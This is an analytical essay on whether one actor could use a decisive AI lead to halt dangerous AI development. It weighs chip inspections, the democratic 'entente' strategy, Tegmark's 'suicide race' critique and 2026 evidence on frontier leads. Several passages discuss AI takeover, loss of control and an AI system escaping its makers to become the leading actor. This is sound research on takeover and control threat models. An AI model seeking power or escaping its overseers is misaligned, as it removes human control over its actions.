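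|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 27,400 | 3,000 | 325 |
| 5 | 11,500 | 290 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,330 | About 1 | Less than 1 |

If inspectors can reliably find any site with at least *n* chips, and a dangerous run needs *N* chips today, the regime works for

ln(*N*/*n*) / ln(*g*) years,

where *g* is the yearly gain. Inspectors who can find every site with 1,000 chips would have 3.9 years at the middle rate, 10.7 at the slow one and 2.4 at the fast one. At the middle rate, each tenfold improvement in what they can find gives them only about two more years.

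Better chips add to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with the middle estimate for algorithms, this would reduce the cost of a billion-dollar training run to about $780,000 in five years. Using the ends of the interval for algorithms instead gives $31 million and $19,000. A government can probably keep track of everyone who can spend $31 million on computing, but this would be much harder at $19,000 because a great many people could afford it.

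The uncertainty may be even larger. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used a different method and estimated gains of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but they warned that the method is unreliable. At 10 times a year, the inspectors in the example would have two years.

But there is good reason to doubt the bottom rows of the table, where a dangerous run needs only a handful of chips. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale. A common estimate is that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient over ten years, but for very small training runs the gain could be as low as 20 times, less than the gain from hardware. This suggests that small groups catch up more slowly than the formula implies. It doesn't show that a secret laboratory with 1,000 chips would be harmless,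 because a single modern chip could finish one of these very small runs in under a minute.

The same research attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the replacement of an older type of neural network by the transformer, which underlies today's language models. If later progress is as uneven, the inspectors' limits might work for several years before a single discovery made them obsolete.

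Finished models need monitoring too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that improvements made after the main training run add a further threefold gain each year. If people can keep improving existing models, a regime that monitors only large new training runs would miss some of the danger.

A strict halt might slow all this down by leaving fewer people and chips to do the research. But capping the number of chips would not be enough if AI systems were doing the research. Tadepalli simulated AI progress with a fixed amount of computing and a fixed number of human researchers, and progress still accelerated in 49 per cent of the runs. It accelerated only when AI took over more research tasks fast enough and each chip produced enough additional research. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing for experiments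 and training, so 49 per cent may be too high. Even so, a leader who wants a dependable halt would have to control what people run on their chips as well as how many they own.

Enforcement also improves with technology. Cameras and data analysis become cheaper, and the leader's own AI could help find hidden sites. Success depends on whether detection improves faster than the equipment shrinks. But finding smaller sites means inspecting universities, offices and eventually homes, so the regime may succeed only by becoming more like Bostrom's universal surveillance.

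### Whether a limited act avoids the problem of rule

A limited act seems to have an important advantage over these plans, because the leader stops one danger without having to govern anyone. The table below compares the two approaches using rough judgements.

| Plan | Alignment demanded | Durability | Power concentrated | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strike on rivals' chips | High, but for a bounded task | Probably a few years | Great during the strike, then less if the leader stands down | Owners can replace chips, but not lives lost in a war |
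| Imposed control of chips, data and models | Moderate, with people making the decisions | As long as detection keeps up and the leader stays ahead | High, though at first over one industry | Fairly good early on, worse as surveillance spreads |
| Preventive policing and global governance | Moderate, for recognizing dangerous activity | Long, if every state takes part | Very high | Poor |
| AI nanny | Very high | Up to 200 years, or longer if relaunched | Almost total | Very poor before the handover |
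| Sovereign AI following idealized wishes | Highest | Indefinite | Total | Only if the AI predicts that humanity would want it |

A lasting plan makes the intervention more likely to work (condition W), but also makes it more important that the controllers don't ruin the future themselves (N). Giving the job to an AI makes control harder to achieve (K).

The strike looks better than the other plans on concentration of power only if the leader actually stands down. After a strike, other states would know that powerful AI is possible and that a rival had used it against them, so they would have a strong reason to rebuild. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. Bostrom notes that spies helped the Soviet project, but that it would have succeeded without them within another year or two.

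To prevent rebuilding, someone has to find out who is doing it, decide which projects are dangerous and stop them. A leader that does this through occasional raids is doing the work of the imposed regime described above, even if it never calls itself a government, and it would face the same limits. If it can't find sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, its raids will stop protecting anyone once a dangerous run needs fewer than that, which would happen in about four years at the middle rate.

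Limited controls do not always lead to world government. More than seventy years after the first atomic bombs, only nine states had nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and other efforts against proliferation that no world government enforced. Bostrom likewise says his argument supports only the power to suppress what nearly everyone strongly opposes. A leader could ban one kind of research and leave countries to run their own schools, courts and taxes. But nuclear controls work largely because bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. AI might lose its equivalent barrier within a few years. A leader also might not want to give up the tools for finding small AI projects, which would be useful against political opponents.

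A leader could use a limited act to delay dangerous AI development without having to keep control afterwards if researchers solved alignment during the delay and safe AI systems could then defend the world against unsafe ones. The leader could then publish the solution and let others build AI. If unsafe systems still had the advantage over safe ones, a single group that ignored the solution could cause a catastrophe, so somebody would have to keep preventing that even after alignment was solved.

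## The plan for a coalition of democracies to lead

Someone would have to carry out a strike on rivals' chips or run a lasting system of inspections. Since 2024, several people who run or have worked at leading AI companies have proposed that the United States and other democracies take on this role. These countries would get well ahead in AI and use their lead to set the terms on which everyone else develops it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called this an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), after the title of a paper that the research organization RAND was about to publish. Anthropic is one of the companies that might build the decisive AI, so his essays also give some idea of what a leading actor might want to do with it.

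### Why democracies should get there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case a few months earlier in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He expected AGI to speed up AI research so much that superintelligence would follow about a year later. According to the EA Forum's *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thought superintelligence would accelerate every field of science and technology, giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage. He considered China a serious competitor and feared that, if it won, it could set up a stable worldwide totalitarian regime. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), he said the contest would decide whether liberal democracy survives and "what the world order for the next century will be".

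Aschenbrenner also wanted a large lead for safety. He thought aligning superhuman AI would be difficult but probably possible, and that a leader only a few weeks ahead would not have time to stop and do it properly. He expected the US government to recognize all this around 2027 and take over the work in what he called "The Project". He thought it would need a sane chain of command, a coalition of democracies and a regime to stop superintelligence from spreading. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, argued for a US-led coalition in the Washington Post in July 2024.

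Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. It can help either side in a conflict, and may even help autocrats more by improving propaganda and surveillance. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives, both to avoid defeat and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. He describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

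### From chips to a world order

Under the plan, the coalition first secures its own supply of advanced chips and denies its adversaries both the chips and the machines for making them. It then builds larger AI systems as fast as it can and uses them to gain clear military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of AI for any country that supports the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States began to share civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries join, the worst adversaries become isolated, and eventually they are better off giving up the competition than facing a stronger opponent.

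The later steps fail if the early ones do, because a government that can build equally good AI for itself has little reason to accept the coalition's terms. The offer therefore depends on the controls on chips. Their effectiveness seemed doubtful in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the performance of the best American models at a lower cost. Amodei (2025) replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's progress made the controls more important. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes him as saying that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

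Amodei argued that the world will be "bipolar" if China can get millions of chips, and otherwise "unipolar", at least for a time, because only the United States and its allies will have such AI. A critic's blog post, Hugging Face's *Why we (don't) need export control*, quotes his warning that a bipolar world might not stay balanced, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses. He therefore sees equality between the two sides as dangerous in itself, which leaves very little room for a negotiated balance.

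The LessWrong post also raises the objection that China and several other countries could steal the first such models almost immediately, so controls on chips would not leave the coalition with AI that nobody else had. A charitable reading in the same discussion is that the thieves would have too few chips to run as many copies. This is a reasonable answer if the coalition's advantage comes from having millions of AI engineers and strategists against only thousands, but a poor one if a few thousand copies are enough to design a terrible weapon or build the next generation of AI. Aschenbrenner took theft more seriously, and thought most American work on AI safety would be irrelevant if other countries stole the finished models.

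Better algorithms also limit how long the controls can hold back a rival. If algorithms become 3.22 times as efficient each year, the middle estimate given earlier, a rival with the same algorithms but a tenth of the coalition's chips will need about two years to match a training run that the coalition can do today. If the coalition keeps improving at the same rate, it stays about two years ahead. That lead is useful, but whether it is decisive depends on how much one generation of AI can do that the previous one could not.

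### A few years' lead or an "eternal 1991"

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want a lead, but not always one of the same length. In his 2024 essay, Amodei says that even a temporary advantage would be enough, then hopes that democracies can make it durable. He calls the optimistic outcome an "eternal 1991", a world in which liberal democracy keeps the dominant position it seemed to have when the Soviet Union collapsed. By January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wanted only to slow autocracies down for a few years by denying them chips. He did not think a longer delay was possible, because they would learn to make their own.

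| Text | How long the lead lasts | What the coalition does with it | What non-democratic states can expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Long enough to solve alignment, with effects lasting a century | Makes AI safe, then enforces limits on everyone else | Peaceful technology in return for accepting the limits |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Perhaps temporary, ideally permanent | Sets the terms on which AI enters the world | A share of the benefits if they stop competing |
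| Amodei, January 2025 | Temporary at first, perhaps durable if AI builds better AI | Takes a commanding position in the world | No large supply of advanced chips |
| Amodei, January 2026 | A few years | Builds AI more carefully and contains autocracies | No chips, and pressure to limit their abuses |

The short lead and the permanent one are harder to separate than they appear in the table. In his 2026 essay, Amodei worries about a "runaway advantage", the same self-reinforcing lead that the dominance doctrine predicts. He raises it as a reason to keep an authoritarian country from gaining that advantage first. If he is right, a coalition that sought a lead of only a few years might end up permanently ahead without having decided what to do with that position.

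### What the coalition would actually stop

Aschenbrenner's version comes closest to early stabilization. He wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear weapons. In return for help with peaceful nuclear technology, other countries accepted a nonproliferation system ultimately backed by American military power. The plan might satisfy condition W, an intervention that works, if a similar system covered every dangerous AI project and a single government project replaced the competing American companies.

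Amodei's version would stop much less of the dangerous development. Rivals who accept the bargain give up competing with the democracies, but the democracies' own companies, which have the most chips, carry on. A coalition could therefore win the contest completely and still suffer a catastrophe caused by one of its members.

His 2026 essay deals with the others briefly. He suggests that democracies could manage the race between their own companies with industry standards and regulation under a common legal framework. Their lead over autocracies would give them time to build powerful AI more carefully. For example, if chip controls gave the coalition a three-year lead and it insisted on keeping a one-year lead, it would have two years for extra testing and alignment research.

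Someone would still have to make the companies use the three-year buffer for safety. If each company fears its domestic rivals more than it fears China, they could use all three years to build faster. Amodei himself reported that American policymakers had largely rejected export controls and moderate regulation because of the trillions of dollars a year that AI is expected to generate. Winning the international contest would remove the argument that regulation helps China, which ought to make rules easier to pass, but the financial incentive to oppose them would remain.

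### An offer that autocrats may not want

Amodei's hopes for what will happen inside the countries that accept the bargain also weaken it. In 2024 he wanted democracies to use superior AI to counter autocratic propaganda and to provide information that no government could block. He imagined a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down the Milošević government in Serbia, in every dissident's pocket. The commentary *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* identifies the new part of the plan as offering autocracies the benefits of AI to persuade them to stop competing, and then using the same technology against them.

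An autocrat who reads the essay may expect that joining the coalition would bring better medicine and then a well-equipped revolution. Such a ruler may prefer to stay out, even if the population would be far better off inside. Amodei's later essay makes the offer look worse to autocrats, because he wants democracies to be able to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" and considers the view that people could no longer accept autocracy once powerful AI exists.

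The best defence is that a ruler who refuses would face a much stronger opponent, and might prefer losing control slowly to losing it quickly. Amodei also expects the change to be gradual and to come largely from better health, education and mental well-being. That may persuade a government that mostly wants prosperity. A government that mainly wants to stay in power would probably need a promise that the coalition will leave its internal affairs alone, and making that promise would mean giving up one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting democracies to lead.

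### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, published the best-known attack on the plan within weeks of Amodei's first essay. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) argues that the plan assumes developers can control the AI they build. Tegmark says the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls a race to AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either finishes before anyone knows how to control the result.

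His argument depends on two claims. The first is that AGI will probably arrive before anyone solves the control problem. He points out that forecast dates for AGI have moved much closer, while alignment has proved harder than many researchers expected. Most alignment work has trained language models not to say bad things, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions. The second claim is that the plan makes matters worse, because a Western race almost guarantees a Chinese one and both sides will then cut corners.

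Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He would not accept a company's claim that its plan was secret, because a company that lost the race would still be better off if the winner kept control of its system. This is a good argument against keeping safety methods secret, but it doesn't show that no method will work, and a company might sincerely expect to find one while developing the system.

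Amodei answers this in a 2026 essay, though he isn't replying directly to Tegmark. He accepts that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control, and that training them is "more an art than a science". But he thinks the argument that they will inevitably seek power is vague, and that people have mistaken it for a proof. In his experience, models have a wide range of humanlike motives learned from human writing, rather than a single goal they pursue relentlessly. He considers AI takeover a real risk, but thinks researchers have a good chance of dealing with it in time, particularly if they have a buffer.

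How much this disagreement matters is easier to see with numbers. Let *q* be the chance that whoever builds powerful AI first loses control of it, *a* the chance that an autocracy is first, and *b* the chance that an autocracy in control of such AI causes an existential catastrophe. If losing control is always a catastrophe and a democratic victory never is, the chance of catastrophe is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *a* × *b*.

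Suppose, purely for illustration, that the entente strategy reduces *a* from 0.5 to 0.2 and that *b* is 0.5.

| Chance of losing control | Catastrophe without the strategy | Catastrophe with the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 40 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 92.5 per cent | 91 per cent |

Who wins matters a great deal if control is likely, but the coalition's victory changes almost nothing if control is very unlikely. If hurrying makes the loss of control more likely, the strategy can do harm even when the initial risk is fairly low. In this example, where the risk starts at 20 per cent, the strategy would do more harm than good if it raised the risk above 33 per cent.

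A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought this was the real point of dispute. He guessed that Amodei put the chance of AI doom at 5 to 25 per cent and the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50 to 75 per cent. Those numbers would explain why Amodei wants to race, but they are only the commenter's guesses. Tegmark replied that even someone with such beliefs would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He argued that both sides could instead go on building powerful AI that they know how to control, and that nuclear deterrence would keep either from conquering the other.

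Under this alternative, which Tegmark calls the tool AI strategy, each country would set safety standards for its own benefit, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its makers could give a quantitative guarantee of safety. He notes that regulators expect a nuclear reactor's chance of meltdown to be below 0.0001 per cent a year. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately and then join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into doing the same. For everyone else, this would look much like a halt imposed by two superpowers, so Tegmark's proposal has more in common with early stabilization than his title suggests.

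Commenters objected that Tegmark had defined tool AI as AI that people can control, which makes it safe by definition and leaves the hard problem of ensuring that control to others. Another pointed out that a harmless but very capable assistant could write the code for a harmful system if a user asked. Tegmark answered that sensible standards would ban unrestricted assistants of that kind too. He is probably right that a great deal of useful AI could pass such standards, but regulators would have to work out which systems are too dangerous to allow before a careless user caused harm with one.

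Amodei's strongest objection to waiting is political. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and nobody had a meaningful way to enforce an agreement with them. Tegmark thinks the Chinese leadership would stop out of self-interest, since it would lose control of AGI just as the Americans would. His prediction depends on whether China's leaders share his estimate of *q*, and the commenters who discussed the evidence did not find it very strong.

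### Making one country safer

Some critics doubt the plan even if its AI stays under control, because a policy that makes the United States safer may not make the world safer. The EA Forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner's story helps create the danger it describes. Once governments see superintelligence mainly as a weapon that their enemies must not get first, each has a reason to build it.

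The essay relies on work by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who asked why states did so little to remove existential threats during the twentieth century. He argued that officials could treat a threat such as the atomic bomb as a danger to their own nation or as a danger to humanity. They usually took the national view, which led them to military force and deterrence. The other view would have favoured limiting the weapons themselves.

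Amodei's best reply is that China's plans don't depend on what American essayists write. He says China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so selling it chips only helps it along. This argument is strong for chips but weaker for superintelligence, because a government can want a chip industry for ordinary economic reasons without intending to build a decisive weapon. If that government heard that its main rival intended to build such a weapon and then offer terms, it might well decide to build one too.

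Amodei's argument about nuclear deterrence has the same problem. He is not sure that nuclear weapons would protect a country against powerful AI, which might find hidden submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect a launch. He gives this as a reason to fear an autocracy with superior AI. But a Chinese planner could reason the same way about the entente, and might consider striking before it was too late.

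The years after 1991 are also relevant to the phrase "eternal 1991". The United States had no military equal and wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but its superiority did not give it control over the technology, even in far weaker countries. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and neither has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Supporters of the entente can answer that AI would give the coalition a much larger advantage than the United States ever had. Amodei compares a war against a country with vastly better AI to one "between humans and mice". This only partly answers the objection, because the United States probably could have destroyed much of the Indian and Pakistani programmes if it had been willing to bomb them. It decided that the consequences would be too severe. AI might make them less severe by making an operation quick and bloodless, but the coalition's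 members would still have to agree to attack countries that had not attacked them.

### Whether the coalition would stay democratic and united

Amodei's emphasis changed most on who might misuse the lead. In his 2024 essay, he treats democracies mainly as needing protection. In 2026 he lists the actors who might use AI to seize power, in order of severity, and puts democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party. AI companies, including his own, are fourth. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need against autocracy but which can also attack the body it protects.

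Amodei argues that existing safeguards work partly because abusing power takes many people. An army can't easily turn against its own citizens, because some of the thousands of soldiers needed will refuse. Drones and AI analysts won't refuse unless someone designs them to, so a handful of officials could do what once took a whole army. Amodei's main fear is that there will be too few "fingers on the button". The law may not help much either. He thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation in public places. This used to be pointless because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out how loyal each citizen is.

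He therefore wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This rule completely forbids mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Fully autonomous weapons and AI that plans strategy are harder cases, because a democracy may need them to defend itself. He suggests close oversight of these, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive, and would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment.

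The magazine Current Affairs thought this missed the main problem. It accused Amodei of "a shockingly simplistic view of international relations", in which good democracies must stop bad autocracies, and argued that the American government then in power was itself a reason for alarm. The Decoder reported that critics also pointed to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. A supplier can write limits into a contract, but it has much less influence if the government can switch suppliers or change the law.

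Amodei defends the plan by saying that he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have powerful AI, and that democratic governments are still the best placed to do it. That comparison may well be right, but it is about democracies in general, and the plan would give the lead to the particular leaders in office in the critical years. Amodei acknowledges that some democratic safeguards are already eroding. A voter in 2024 could not have known who would hold power when the decisive system arrived, and the coalition's rivals have even less reason to trust whoever that turns out to be.

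The allies may also have doubts. At first they would have real influence over the United States, because it depends on them for essential parts of the supply chain, including advanced chips from Taiwan and the Dutch machines that print them. If AI then helped the United States make everything at home, the allies would lose that influence just as American power became overwhelming. The coalition would still formally exist, but its smaller members would be in much the same position as the countries outside it.

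While the United States still needs its allies, they could try to prevent this by asking for guarantees such as shared control of the largest data centres or a veto over military uses of the most capable systems. These guarantees would make it harder for one government to misuse the lead and improve the chance of an acceptable result (N). They would also slow the coalition down and let more people block an operation against a rival, so the coalition would be less likely to act in time (A). A government that expected to win alone might refuse to share control, and an ally that was refused would have good reason to start its own programme.

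## Whether one actor would have a decisive lead

Every plan for early stabilization, including the entente strategy, requires one actor to get very far ahead. Condition L requires a decisive strategic advantage, which means more than having the best AI. The leader must be able to overrule everyone else who could build dangerous AI, including governments with armies and nuclear weapons. Nobody seems to have a lead that large today, so the estimate depends mostly on whether today's small leads would grow.

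### How three months can become thirty

People usually measure a lead in AI by time. A rival is three months behind if it can do today what the leader could do three months ago. How much this matters depends on how fast the leader is moving. If AI systems take over AI research and make progress *s* times as fast as it is now, a rival that is *m* months behind will be missing

*m* × *s*

months of progress at today's pace. At ten times the speed, a three-month lead is therefore worth thirty months.

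*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which the century after 1925 happens ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, so a rival three months behind would be starting its own project on the day of the attack.

For a more recent comparison, the research organization Epoch AI combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about thirteen months later (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). At that rate of about 15 points a year, thirty months of progress would add about 37 points, almost the whole difference between the original GPT-4 (126) and Astra.

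| Present lead | Gap at today's pace | At 3 times the pace | At 10 times | At 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1 year | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 7 months | 7 months | 1.75 years | 5.8 years | 17.5 years |

These gaps take the full length of the lead to open, because the leader works at the higher speed for that long before the rival speeds up too. After that, the gap stays the same unless the leader accelerates again. If the leader runs out of improvements to make, a rival three months behind catches up three months later.

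### Why a front-runner might pull away

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that whether one project gets a decisive lead depends mainly on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before another starts. If it takes decades, ideas have time to spread and several projects will probably stay close. He thought either outcome was possible for anything in between.

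He expected a leader to pull away because of what he called the crossover, the point after which an AI's own work accounts for most of its further improvement. Before the crossover, most improvements come from the rest of the world, so competitors benefit from them too. Afterwards, most come from inside the project, which can keep them to itself. Suppose two projects are six months apart, and each needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the crossover and another three to reach superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence in month twelve, three months before the rival reaches the crossover.

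Bostrom also expected copying to be slow, since a group that got hold of a competitor's code might need months to change its approach. This argument seems less convincing now, because a well-equipped thief could run a stolen model almost immediately, though improving it would take more skill.

A company would also start from a very small base. One that spends $100 billion a year accounts for less than a thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to become roughly a thousand times as productive to match everyone else. It might not need to match the whole economy, though, because armed forces account for only a few per cent of it, and a small group can sometimes win by exploiting other people's divisions. A few hundred Spaniards brought down the Aztec empire with the help of many thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic.

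### What closes a gap

The most detailed sceptical case is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They accept that AGI may arrive soon, but doubt that the first actor to build it could dominate the others.

One reason a leader might not have a decisive lead is that rivals could steal its models. Security specialists use a five-level scale, where the highest level is enough to keep out the best-equipped governments. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it very unlikely that a few months of quick fixes would get them to four or five. A rival that could steal each new model would fall behind in capability only between thefts, though it might be able to run fewer copies.

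A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it. In distillation, developers train their own model on a better model's answers, which they can often get as ordinary paying customers. A leader could prevent this by keeping its best system to itself, but it would lose the revenue from selling access.

Knowledge also spreads through published ideas and through researchers, who still move between leading laboratories and between countries. Many strong models are free to download. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this as evidence that there is no real race to AGI yet. But if a race did begin, governments would probably restrict both the movement of researchers and the release of models, so a secretive project might be able to get further ahead than today's leaders are. Secrecy would also slow the leader to the extent that it had been learning from others.

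Diminishing returns help followers because advancing the frontier takes more work than reaching a point that someone else has already found. They also limit how much a leader gains from having more researchers. If each improvement takes twice as much research as the one before, ten times as much research yields only about three more improvements. For progress to be ten times as fast, AI has to add research effort faster than the problems get harder. This is possible, since a better algorithm might help an AI find the next one. In Tadepalli's simulations, progress accelerated in about half of the runs even with fixed computing power. Rivals could also sabotage a leader that seemed to be pulling far ahead.

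### The leads of 2026

The lead among AI companies changes often. GPT-4 ranked first on Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023. As of June 2026, seventeen models have ranked first since then, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

Companies held the lead somewhat longer than individual models did, because a company's new model can replace its own older one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

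The leading models were especially close in autumn 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164, but Lee found that Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a competing index, ranked Fable 5.1 first overall. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, had tied Astra at the top of Epoch's index. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within a ten-day period, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon briefly held first place on the Artificial Analysis index before Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

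The lead is much larger if the leading actor is a country. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, and about 10 per cent to China. With equally good models, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China.

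At present, competing companies share that advantage. If the US government merged their projects, as Aschenbrenner expected it to, the nearest rival would be months behind instead of weeks. Someone who thinks a merger is likely should give condition L a higher probability than someone who expects the companies to stay independent.

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their lag behind the best closed models shows how long a capability takes to become available to almost everybody. Epoch AI estimates that from January to late May 2026 this lag was about four months on average, or 8 points on the index. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up when the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

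Hacking is one of the more relevant skills in a contest between states. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as a leading closed model from nearly seven months earlier. During most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

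It isn't clear that this gap is still shrinking. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October a newer version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a separate hacking index, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

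Several of these figures probably understate the lead. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate more on the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their most capable systems, so a company could be months further ahead than its products suggest.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Leads of a few months become decisive only if progress gets much faster. A capabilities index gives at best indirect evidence of such a speedup. Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart and colleagues say is higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted. Fable 5.1 had scored 166 in October. At the previous year's pace, the 8-point gain would have taken about six months, but the two models were little more than two months apart.

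AI doing AI research is only one possible explanation for faster progress. The AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months, which could raise the pace even if people did all the research. One unusually good model may also be an exception rather than part of a trend.

A more direct test produced less impressive results. Epoch gave six AI models eleven realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether they could automate the organization. Mantell and Stewart reported that the answer was "not yet". Epoch mostly studies AI rather than building it, so the result is weaker evidence about engineers in an AI laboratory.

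Even heavy use of AI may not speed research up very much. If AI does 80 per cent of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes five times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to remove 90 per cent of the time, including time spent waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. Figures for the share of code that AI writes therefore don't show how much faster research is going. It would be much stronger evidence of a large speed-up if a laboratory's algorithms began to improve several times faster while its computing power and staff stayed the same.

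### Ahead of today's rivals or tomorrow's

By the time anyone builds a superintelligence, their rivals will also have better AI than they do now, so it might not be able to defeat them even if it could defeat the world as it is today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain this with numbered levels of capability. An actor at level 30 might be able to dominate rivals at level 15, but its actual rivals may be at level 29. People who argue for racing often assume that some level gives a decisive advantage over the one just below it, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no obvious reason why any would.

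This is a good reason not to treat the arrival of AGI as a finishing line, but it is weaker if progress accelerates very quickly. If a new level takes two months at today's pace, the fifteen levels between 15 and 30 would take thirty months. At ten times the speed they would take three months, so a developer with a three-month lead could reach level 30 before its nearest rival passed level 15. The numbers are only illustrative, but the sceptical case depends on something closing the gap or preventing the acceleration.

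Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that even if AI did improve itself that quickly, people would be more likely to lose control of it, and then no human actor would hold the advantage. That may be true, but anyone using the five conditions should count it under control (K), because counting it against the lead as well would lower the estimate twice for the same reason. An AI system that had escaped its makers could still be the leading actor. Without this argument, their case rests on theft, imitation and the difficulty of getting far enough ahead, and they call the question open.

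### Turning software into power

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that advances in AI are unlikely to lead quickly to military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as ships or drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to produce them rapidly.

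Suppose a new weapon takes two years to design and three years to produce in useful numbers. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast but doesn't affect production, the programme takes about 38 months instead of 60. A rival that has the same help but starts three months later will get its weapons only three months after the leader, even though the leader may have been ahead by what would have been thirty months of research without AI.

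*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise expects more acceleration in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, than in those that need slow or expensive experiments. AI might eventually speed up factories too. Until then, the leader would have to rely on methods that need little manufacturing, such as hacking, persuasion and better use of existing military forces. A large state already has those forces, but a company would need to get a government's help or take control of its weapons.

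Capabilities indices measure almost none of this. They don't include how many copies of a model its owner can run, what weapons the owner can build, or whether soldiers and officials would follow the owner's orders. Even hacking tests leave out much of what matters in a conflict. For example, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders.

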